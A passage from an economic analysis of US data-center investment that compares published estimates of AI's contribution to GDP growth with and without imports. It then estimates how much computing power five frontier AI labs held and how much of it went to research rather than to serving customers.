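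Other choices about the baseline change the estimate more. If the trend is fitted to shares of GDP, as in Epoch AI's version, ordinary spending grows with the economy to about $214 billion, which leaves $192 billion for AI. A dollar trend fitted only to 2015 through 2019 gives $159 billion of ordinary spending and $247 billion for AI. That shorter period leaves out the jump in computer buying during the pandemic, much of it presumably laptops for people working at home. Above-trend computer spending in mid-2026 was therefore between 0.6% and 0.8% of GDP, depending on the baseline.

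The estimates for 2024 are much less reliable. Investment in computers that year was $179 billion. AI accounts for about $10 billion of that when measured against the dollar trend from 2015 to 2022, and about $30 billion against the pre-pandemic trend. Measured against the trend in shares of GDP, the estimate is negative, even though companies were buying large numbers of AI servers. Weak demand for ordinary computers after the pandemic surge was probably hiding the early part of the boom. Estimates of growth between 2024 and 2025 may therefore be too high, because the 2024 figures leave out some AI spending.

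The baseline will also become less reliable over time. Soto and colleagues warn that changes unrelated to AI increasingly affect the gap between the old trend and actual spending. By late 2026, analysts are extending a trend that ended almost four years earlier. For now, spending is so far above the trend that these changes probably account for little of the difference.

### Estimates as shares of GDP

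Published estimates range from less than 1% to 4% of GDP, mostly because they count different things. The table gives the definition used for each estimate. The shares in the first three rows assume GDP of about $29 trillion in 2024, $31 trillion in 2025 and $32 to $33 trillion in 2026.

| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, from Peck | Data-center construction | – | 0.2% (October) | 0.3% (October) |
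| BEA | All computers and peripheral equipment | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% (2nd quarter) |
| Brandsaas and colleagues | Construction and above-trend computers | 0.2% (4th quarter) | 0.6% (4th quarter) | 0.9% (2nd quarter) |
| Epoch AI | Construction, computers and networking | – | – | 1.4% (1st quarter) |
| Apricitas | Construction, computers and all software | – | 3.5% (3rd quarter) | – |
| Jason Furman | All information processing equipment and software | – | 4% (1st half) | – |

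In the row for Brandsaas and colleagues, the 2024 and 2025 figures come from their simulations, and the 2026 figure comes from applying their trend method to newer official data. The last estimate is by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, as reported in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Data center investment drives US economy growth*.

The last two rows are higher than the others mostly because they include software. Apricitas attributes more than $750 billion of its roughly $1 trillion total to software. A growing part of that software spending is for AI, but it also covers payroll systems, video games and all the other software that businesses write or buy, so neither 3.5% nor 4% is a sensible estimate of data-center investment.

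The mid-2026 figures put investment in the data centers themselves at about 1% to 1.6% of GDP. The low end, about $315 billion a year, counts construction, at least $25 billion of networking, and only the above-trend part of computer spending. The high end, about $500 billion, counts every computer that US businesses bought. Even the high end is well below the roughly $700 billion that US technology companies appear to be spending in the US. Warehouses and land account for part of the gap. The rest may include servers that companies assemble themselves, and generators and other power equipment that BEA records in other categories.

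## How much data-center investment adds to US growth

Data-center investment makes up only 1% to 1.6% of US GDP, but by one well-known estimate, technology spending accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs' chief economist attributes almost none of that year's growth to AI investment. Both estimates use much the same official data. They differ mainly because of which spending they count, whether they subtract imports, and how fast the rest of the economy was growing.

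### How a small category can account for most growth

A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If a category makes up 4% of GDP and grows 28%, it contributes about 1.1 percentage points. That is 93% of growth when GDP grows 1.2%, but 37% when GDP grows 3%. The share is smaller in the second case because the rest of the economy grows faster.

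Data-center investment's contribution to growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. If companies buy $400 billion of servers every year, those purchases add nothing to growth after the first year. If purchases then fall to $350 billion, the contribution turns negative, though the stock of computers may still be growing. A small contribution is therefore weak evidence about research compute, because labs may be getting few new chips or the same large number as the year before.

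### Furman's 92%

Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Without this investment, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

The article's headline attributes this to data centers, but Furman's category includes all software and office computers. It also includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers, as Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*

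The 92% also looks too high for the category Furman chose. BEA estimated at the time that GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of about 1.6%. Furman's share implies that the category contributed about 1.5 of those 1.6 points. But Carpinelli and colleagues report that investment in information processing equipment and software grew at annual rates of 36% and 20% in the two quarters, an average of 28%. Because the category is worth 4% of GDP, that growth would contribute 1.1 points, or about 70% of GDP growth.

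Other estimates for the period are close to 1.1 points. Carpinelli and colleagues cite that figure from J.P. Morgan and a 70% share from the research firm Evercore ISI. The consulting firm EY estimates the contribution at 1.3 points in the first quarter and 1 point in the second, even though it also counts research and development, data-center buildings and power infrastructure. Furman may have combined the inflation-adjusted series differently. As an estimate before subtracting imports, 70% has better support than 92%.

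Both shares are now out of date, because BEA has revised GDP. Brown charts growth of 0.1% and 4% for the same two quarters, an average of about 2%. If the revisions left technology's contribution unchanged, Furman's 1.5 points would now be 72% of growth, and the 1.1 points would be 54%.

Shares of growth can also add up to more than 100%, because some categories reduce growth. By Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, consumer spending added 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.7 in the second, so on average it accounted for about two-thirds of growth as first reported. Adding Furman's 92% brings the total to nearly 160%. Imports of computers were among the categories that reduced growth.

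### What is left after imports

Suppose a cloud company buys a server for $100, and $80 of the price pays for parts and assembly abroad. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $80, so GDP rises by $20. People and companies in the United States earned that $20 by helping to produce and install the server. An estimate like Furman's counts the whole $100.

Much of what goes into AI servers is made abroad. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and other companies assemble many of the servers outside the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues find that US server imports in the first three quarters of 2025 were almost double those of a year earlier and came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed in which AI-related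 products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. About half of those AI-related imports were computer hardware, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems.

The table uses data from Carpinelli and colleagues to compare technology investment before and after subtracting imports in the first three quarters of 2025. Their gross figures are contributions to investment growth, so the table multiplies them by investment's share of GDP, about 18%, to get contributions to GDP growth.

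| 2025, percentage points at annual rates | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, as then reported | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Technology investment before imports | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| of which software | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Technology investment after imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Imports made the most difference in the first quarter, when investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104% but imports of computers and peripherals grew at 236%. Technology contributed much more to growth than consumer spending did that quarter before subtracting imports, but slightly less after subtracting them.

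Carpinelli and colleagues put the average contribution after imports at around 20% of growth, but their figures for the three quarters average 0.37 points of contribution and 2.5% growth, which is a share of about 15%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even the largest contributions that round to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points would give only 17%. Oliver Allen of the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted in Edwards (2026), *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, gives a similar estimate for the same three quarters, attributing 0.3 points of the 2.5% to AI-related sectors, or 12%.

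Before subtracting imports, the share for those three quarters was much higher. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, measured the contribution of AI-related hardware, software, research and development, and data centers. Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026) gives the result as 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.81 points for similar categories in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. The 0.97 points were 39% of average growth over the three quarters. Gizmodo applies the 39% to the third quarter alone, probably by mistake, since 0.97 points would have been only 23% of that quarter's growth.

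The table shows that software added about 1.1 points over the three quarters, about the same as all technology investment after subtracting imports. The extra imports almost exactly offset purchases of computers and other equipment. So the 15% that remains after the correction is roughly the contribution of software, much of which has nothing to do with AI, and the hardware in data centers added close to nothing.

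This helps explain why Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, as Gizmodo reports. An estimate limited to hardware would be near zero, but including all software would make it higher. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* rejects the idea that imports cancelled out the whole contribution, but suggests that this idea may now be the consensus among more sophisticated observers.

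Subtracting imports from data-center investment's contribution to growth removes information that is useful for detecting research inside AI companies, because an imported server can train a model just as well as an American one. The contribution before subtracting imports is therefore the better guide to how quickly companies are adding computing power, while the contribution after subtracting them measures how much the purchases added to US production. In early 2025, the contribution was very large before subtracting imports and small afterward.

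### Where the import correction can go wrong

Imports and investment do not always fall in the same quarter. If a company imports servers in March and installs them in May, the imports count in the first quarter and the investment in the second. The delay doesn't affect GDP, because BEA counts the servers as inventories until they are installed. But an analyst who subtracts imports from investment and ignores inventories will understate growth in the first quarter and overstate it in the second. Tariffs make this mismatch more likely. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, write that part of the jump in computer imports in 2025 came from companies buying ahead of tariffs.

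Chip design can cause a different error. When the United States imports a server with an Nvidia chip, the price includes Nvidia's profit, much of which the company earned by designing the chip in the United States. Statisticians should count that income as an export of services. If they miss some of it, as Carpinelli and colleagues think they might, the accounts subtract American work as though it were foreign. Fortune (2025) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis which estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from official figures.

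Counting production by industry avoids the import problem, because an industry's value added includes only what it produces in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues add up the contributions of computer manufacturing, data processing and related information services, and computer systems design. The total was 0.5 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. They find smaller contributions from investment after subtracting imports, 0.3 and 0.6 points in those quarters. The industry figures include the services that existing data centers sell and a lot of ordinary IT work, so they measure how fast the technology sector is growing rather than how much it is building.

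### The Federal Reserve's formula and results

For more recent quarters, the most carefully documented estimates are those of Soto and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists. They count software, data-center construction, power facilities, and computers and peripherals. For each category they use a formula that amounts to this:

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × growth during the quarter + a small correction

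Multiplying a quarter's growth by four gives an annual rate without compounding, whereas the headline GDP growth rate is compounded. To calculate each category's share of the correction, the difference between these two rates is multiplied by the category's current share of GDP.

Suppose a category makes up 2% of GDP and grows 8.3% in a quarter when GDP grows 0.8%. Its contribution to annualized GDP growth is 2% × 4 × 8.3%, or about 0.66 points, plus a correction of less than a thousandth of a point. Multiplying the 2% share by the category's compounded annual growth rate of 37.4% would give 0.75 points, so this shortcut overstates the contribution of fast-growing categories.

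Soto and colleagues then add the contribution of net exports of computers, peripherals and parts, which is negative when imports grow faster than exports. Households buy some of the imported computers, and those purchases are not investment. The official tables don't separate them, so the economists count only a fraction of computer imports, equal to imports of capital goods divided by imports of capital and consumer goods. They treat exports the same way. If the country imported $3 of capital goods for every $2 of consumer goods, they would count 60% of computer imports. The fraction is based on all kinds of capital and consumer goods, from machine tools to clothing, and businesses probably buy a larger share of imported computers than this fraction. If so, the formula subtracts too little and the results are somewhat too high.

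The note presents its results as a chart, but Axios gives numbers for two quarters. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 points before imports, and 0.14 points after subtracting 0.61 for net imports. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed about 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for net imports, so the contribution before imports was nearly 1.2 points.

The contribution after imports rose fivefold from one quarter to the next, from 0.14 to 0.73, while the contribution before imports grew by a little over half. Much of the jump came from imports, which may have arrived in one quarter for installation in the next, so it does not show that the building of data centers suddenly accelerated.

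GDP grew 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so the 0.73 points were 35% of growth. Platypus Economics, a newsletter, quotes a higher estimate from Oliver Allen for the same quarter, that AI investment accounted for about half of growth even after subtracting imports. The newsletter also calculates that AI-related spending, at 4% to 5% of the economy, produced more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters, before subtracting imports.

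### Shares when GDP barely grows or falls

A share of growth is meaningless in a quarter when GDP falls. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment contributed 0.3 percentage points after subtracting imports, while GDP, as first reported, shrank 0.6%. Dividing one by the other gives −50%, which suggests that the investment hurt growth when it helped. A category that had shrunk and dragged GDP down would get a positive share. BEA has since revised that quarter to growth of 0.1%, so the same 0.3-point contribution now gives a share of 300%.

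Very slow growth makes these shares nearly as hard to interpret. GDP grew 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the latest figure. Soto and colleagues found a contribution of 0.14 points for that quarter, which is 70% of growth. The share for the following quarter was half that, even though the contribution was five times as large. Before subtracting imports, the share in late 2025 is about 375%.

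Contributions in percentage points avoid this problem, and shares are more reliable when averaged over a year or more. Furman's half-year combined a quarter in which GDP fell with a strong one, so total growth was small and one category could easily account for most of it. Any 2025 estimate that covers only part of the year depends heavily on which quarters it includes.

### Estimates for 2026

Knightley, whose analysis the bank ING published in August 2026, compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. This smooths out the timing of imports and avoids dividing by a single weak quarter. For the second quarter of 2026, Knightley gives three shares of growth:

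- 50.2% for all information processing equipment, software and data-center construction
- 44% for computers, peripherals and software only
- 36% for the narrower measure after subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors

The averages over the previous four quarters are similar, at 46.6%, 43.3% and 37%. GDP grew a little over 2% during the year, so the three shares amount to roughly 1.1, 1 and 0.8 percentage points of growth.

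Subtracting imports lowers Knightley's estimate much less than it lowers others. It reduces Knightley's figure by less than a fifth, compared with about half in Carpinelli and colleagues' data for 2025. The difference is probably due to how Knightley adjusts for prices. Monthly US imports of technology products had tripled in two years to $60 billion, while exports were $17 billion. Knightley divides these trade figures by a producer price index for electronic components, on the grounds that chip prices had surged. If that index rose faster than the prices of complete imported servers, the method understates the growth in real imports and overstates the contribution of data-center investment to US growth.

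Knightley also assumes that AI is responsible for all the growth in computers and software. He thinks this slightly exaggerates the result, and puts the contribution at about a third of growth. That is a reasonable upper estimate for the contribution after subtracting imports in the year to mid-2026, but it is high for data centers alone because the measure includes all software.

After subtracting imports, data-center investment appears to have added close to nothing to US growth in the third quarter of 2026, the latest available. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton wrote after BEA's first estimate that AI investment made a large contribution, but a "more modest" one once imports were subtracted. Using BEA's revised data, his co-author Menzie Chinn reported on Econbrowser that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth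 as imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors subtracted.

Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate by analysts at Euler, a Russian firm, that imports of AI equipment reduced third-quarter US growth by about 1.5 points. The estimate leaves out what AI investment added to growth, so it doesn't by itself support Kommersant's conclusion that this investment is holding the US economy back. If investment added about as much as imports removed, as Chinn found, then AI-related spending contributed about 1.5 points before subtracting imports, or about a third of the quarter's 4.3% growth. This figure is rough because Euler's and Chinn's estimates cover different lists of products.

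The estimate that subtracts imports may be too low for that quarter. Chinn subtracts all imports of the products, including those that households bought, and does not add back US exports. Kommersant also links the surge to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due to start on December 4. If companies were stockpiling, some of the equipment went into inventories, which neither estimate counts as AI investment. Hamilton notes that inventories were the biggest change from the previous quarter.

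In November 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The figure is plausible if imports are not subtracted, but it can't be converted into a share of growth because the article gives neither the period nor the method.

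### A comparable figure for 2024

Most analysts began publishing these estimates only in 2025. For 2024, a starting point is BEA's figure for all business investment in computers, which rose by $30 billion that year. Dividing that increase by 2023 GDP of about $28 trillion gives a contribution of 0.1 percentage points to growth in current dollars, before subtracting imports. The same calculation gives 0.3 points for the $92 billion increase in 2025.

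TrendForce's *United States* (2026), a machine-generated note on a BEA series, reports that business equipment and software as a whole added 0.18 percentage points to inflation-adjusted GDP growth in 2024 and 0.42 in 2025, before subtracting imports. GDP grew by just under 3% in 2024, so the category accounted for about 6% of that year's growth. AI's share must have been smaller, because the series also includes items such as trucks and payroll software.

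The 0.42 points for 2025 are less than half of the 0.97 points that Rubinton and Patro found for the first three quarters. One reason is that investment in other kinds of equipment was weak. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, investment in computer and communications equipment grew at a 61% rate while investment in other equipment fell 17%, according to Edwards. Annual figures also compare one year's average with the previous year's, so they respond slowly to a surge. Even so, both BEA series more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. The boom was already visible in Nvidia's sales in 2024 but made little difference to US growth until 2025.

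### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates in order of the period they cover. Unless noted, each measures the change in spending from the previous quarter at an annual rate. Some of the contributions and shares are calculated from the growth rates above.

| Period | Source | What it counts | Imports | Contribution (points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TrendForce | All equipment and software, compared with 2023 | Included | 0.18 | 6% |
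| 2025, 1st half | Furman, from Lichtenberg | Information processing equipment and software | Included | 1.5 | 92% |
| 2025, 1st half | EY | The same, plus R&D, data-center buildings and power | Included | 1.2 | 70% |
| 2025, 2nd quarter | Panday and Gruenwald | Much the same as EY, compared with the 2011–2022 trend | Unclear | GDP 0.5% larger | – |
| 2025, 1st to 3rd quarters | Rubinton and Patro | AI-related hardware, software, R&D and data centers | Included | 0.97 | 39% |
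| 2025, 1st to 3rd quarters | Carpinelli and colleagues | Information processing equipment and software | Subtracted | 0.37 | 15% |
| 2025, 4th quarter | Soto and colleagues | Computers, software, data centers and power | Subtracted | 0.14 | 70% |
| 2026, 1st quarter | Soto and colleagues | Computers, software, data centers and power | Subtracted | 0.73 | 35% |
| 2026, 2nd quarter | Knightley | Information processing equipment, software and data centers, compared with a year earlier | Included | 1.1 | 50% |
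| 2026, 2nd quarter | Knightley | Computers and software, compared with a year earlier | Subtracted | 0.8 | 36% |
| 2026, 3rd quarter | Econbrowser | Computers and software | Subtracted | About 0 | About 0% |

Before subtracting imports, the contributions since early 2025 are mostly close to 1 percentage point. After subtracting them, the contributions range from about zero to 0.8 points. The shares of growth vary much more, and the 70% share for late 2025 corresponds to one of the smallest contributions in the table.

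### Comparison with the earlier trend

Companies were buying more computers and software every year before the AI boom, so part of this spending's contribution to GDP growth would have happened without it. If a category worth 4% of GDP normally grows 8% a year, it adds about 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. If its growth rises to 28%, it adds about 1.1 points, but only 0.8 points of that is above the normal contribution.

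Panday and Gruenwald find that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% larger than it would have been if spending on data centers, power construction, information processing equipment, software, and research and development had kept to its 2011–2022 trend. That difference built up over roughly two and a half years, so it corresponds to only about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

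The same two economists attribute 80% of growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related technology. The figures are compatible because the 80% includes the normal growth of technology spending and is a share of a different total, which leaves out trade, so a server imported from Mexico counts in full. Private domestic demand can also grow much faster than GDP. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew 5.8%, according to BEA, while GDP grew 4.3%.

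### Growth without the boom

A contribution to growth comes from adding up the parts of GDP, so it doesn't show how much growth the country would have lost without the AI boom. To find that out, an economist would have to estimate what the same workers, money and electricity would have done instead. Furman made this point about the 92% figure. Without the boom, he reasoned, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more. Very roughly, that extra growth might have made up half of what AI added. On that assumption, growth in the first half of 2025 would have been about 0.9% without the boom, below the actual 1.6% but well above the 0.1% in the headlines.

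There is some evidence that AI spending displaced other investment. Knightley finds that business investment outside technology fell year over year for six straight quarters, from late 2024 to early 2026, and thinks that technology spending "cannibalised" it. Baker reports that businesses in several parts of the country could not find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centers had been falling since the start of 2025. Many people also blame AI borrowing for most of the one-point rise in the ten-year Treasury rate over the past year, though Baker has doubts.

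These falls had other causes besides AI. Knightley notes that construction of chip factories declined as a government subsidy program ended, and Baker mentions that deportations had worsened the shortage of construction workers. So growth without AI would not necessarily have been just as high.

The boom also created spending that the contributions leave out. AI raised share prices, and people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Knightley estimates this effect from the $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since late 2022. If households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, that is about $500 billion in total, or $144 billion a year, which equals 0.44% of GDP. The estimate overstates AI's effect because it attributes the entire rise in wealth to AI. The extra spending also built up over several years, so the 0.44 points can't be added to a single year's growth.

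People who earn money from building data centers spend some of it, which creates further demand. Chinn expects this effect to be small for most AI equipment, because so much of the money goes abroad and there are few American substitutes for the imports. He expects a larger effect from building data centers and power stations, because more of that money stays in the US.

If these effects were large enough, the boom could even have reduced growth for a time. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for the first half of 2025 average 0.45 points after subtracting imports. If AI displaced half of Furman's 1.5 points, or about 0.7 points, from other sectors, the net effect before any gain from higher share prices would have been slightly negative. Furman's "half" is too rough to prove this, but the accounting is consistent with companies adding huge amounts of computing power in those six months without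 raising total growth.

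## How much of the computing power goes to research

Investment figures do not show who uses the new computers or for what, so analysts have to count chips to estimate research compute, the computing power that labs use for experiments, data generation and training. The fullest counts, from Epoch AI, imply that research at five US frontier labs used very roughly a fifth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

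### Owners and users

The company that buys a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but the labs have to share these with the rest of the business. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly uses data centers owned by its parent company, SpaceX.

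Computing power can also move from one lab to another without any new investment in equipment. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center near Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs, which SpaceXAI had been using.

Ownership may soon become harder to trace. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the company's stock-market prospectus, that Anthropic has begun a program to set up its own data centers. Partners will find and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion.

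### Five labs at the end of 2025

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. The conversion compares each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. For example, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s. The unit measures a chip's theoretical capacity, and a chip that a lab has rented but left idle still counts as used.

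Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the 2025 estimates below, which cover both research and serving customers. Most of the 2024 figures come from the explorer's technical companion, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Thousands of H100-equivalents | End of 2024 (median) | End of 2025 (median) | End of 2025 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
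| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 |
| Sum of the medians | 1,466 | 6,127 | – |

Epoch AI calculates the ranges by drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, computing the total, and repeating this many times. The 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

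The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt runs about 690,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time, which gives an average of roughly 890,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. It also divided OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million it calculated from power capacity.

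The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, is an estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, gave in a memo to its investors. It conflicts with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If Anthropic also had 42% as many chips, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's range.

Evidence from the data centers supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000 more. Anthropic also rented many other chips from Amazon and Google. Its spending may have been low because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, or because much of the capacity arrived late in the year.

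For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the parent company and narrows the figure down:

1. Google owned chips worth about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69% were installed and running, or 3.4 million.
2. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's computing for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025.
3. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, because Google Cloud also sells access to Gemini, and 57% of the other half.
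4. Those shares average 46%, and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million.

Only the second step is based on a statement by Google about how it divides its chips. The range is so wide mainly because of the guesses in the third step.

The Meta estimate is similar. Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half to the lab, based on analysts' estimates and Meta's public statements. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because SpaceX has published details of its two Colossus data centers, which supplied about 554,000 of the total. The documentation gives a slightly newer estimate of 635,000 for SpaceXAI, but the change is too small to affect the sum.

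### Chips that the labs do not use

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all were running, because it takes time to build chips into servers and install them. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running, and if it is six months, about 12 million. If 16 million were running, nearly 10 million of those were not being used for the five labs' work.

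Some of the computing power goes to cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses that about 65% of Google Cloud's AI computing went to purposes other than DeepMind's models, though some of that was rented to Anthropic and so still counts as use by an AI lab.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, are another large use of computing power. Meta's run on large transformers, the same kind of neural network that language models use, and analysts estimated in mid-2025 that they took up 50% to 60% of the company's GPUs. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes recommenders, rather than to generative AI. Data-center investment can therefore surge partly because a company is trying to sell more advertisements.

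The rest includes smaller developers of language models, developers working on video, biology or robotics, and companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Microsoft also uses some of its own chips to sell access to OpenAI's models, perhaps up to a quarter of the number OpenAI uses. Epoch AI has no breakdown of these uses and no estimate of how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon give their own model developers.

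### Research and serving customers

A lab uses its own chips mainly for research and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. No lab has published a count of chips by purpose, so estimates of the split are based on spending.

| Computing costs | Research | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
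| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had little revenue, so they needed few chips to serve customers. The share of OpenAI's computing power that went to research fell as its business grew, which fits the same pattern.

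The fall in OpenAI's research share means its total computing power grew much faster than its research compute. If chips were split the same way as spending, research had about 290,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 870,000 a year later. On that assumption, research compute tripled, while the total grew 4.5-fold and the part that served customers grew more than eightfold.

The $5 billion for 2024 is based partly on an assumption. OpenAI's documents for investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. Without that adjustment, training and research computing together would still be 69% of the total. The documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were forecasts.

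For Anthropic, the $4.1 billion for training comes from a press report, but Epoch AI deduced the $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40%. At that margin, the cost of sales is 60% of revenue, which is $2.7 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion. This calculation counts the entire cost of sales as computing, but the training and inference amounts do add up to $6.8 billion, the same as Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year.

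OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 provide a check on the "about half" figure. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that about $19 billion of the company's spending was on research and development. That sum includes staff costs, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of serving customers.

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives a more useful breakdown of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI booked $10.6 billion as research and development and $6 billion as cost of revenue. By this measure, research took 64% of the computing spending rather than half.

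But OpenAI may have booked some inference as research. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, an earlier article in Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, used other figures to put OpenAI's inference spending on Microsoft's cloud at $5 billion in the first half of 2025. Press reports put OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in those months at only $2.5 billion. If both are correct, at least half of the inference spending was recorded under some other heading. At the first-half rate, inference would have cost $10 billion over the year, leaving only about 40% of the Microsoft bill for research. One-half is a reasonable middle estimate of research's share at OpenAI, but it could be anywhere from 40% to 64%.

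### Anthropic's split in 2026

The 2025 split may already be out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose much less, from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion, but those figures do not separate research from serving.

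If Anthropic had still been spending 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on inference, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the whole bill. Inference must have become much cheaper relative to sales. At 30 cents, for instance, it would have cost $4.9 billion and left 45% of the bill for research. Outsiders can't tell from these totals whether the real figure is higher or lower, and the totals are changing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous two quarters combined.

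### Most research compute is not for final training runs

Measuring a lab's research effort by the cost of training its latest model leaves out most of the computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

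Training published models accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the spending. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research, and models that the companies never released. An outsider who added up the training costs of published models would miss all of this, including the cost of any powerful model that a lab trained only for internal use.

Denain and Wu took total research compute from the Chinese companies' share-listing documents, and from Epoch AI's $5 billion estimate for OpenAI in 2024. For most models, they worked out the cost of the final run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

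cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

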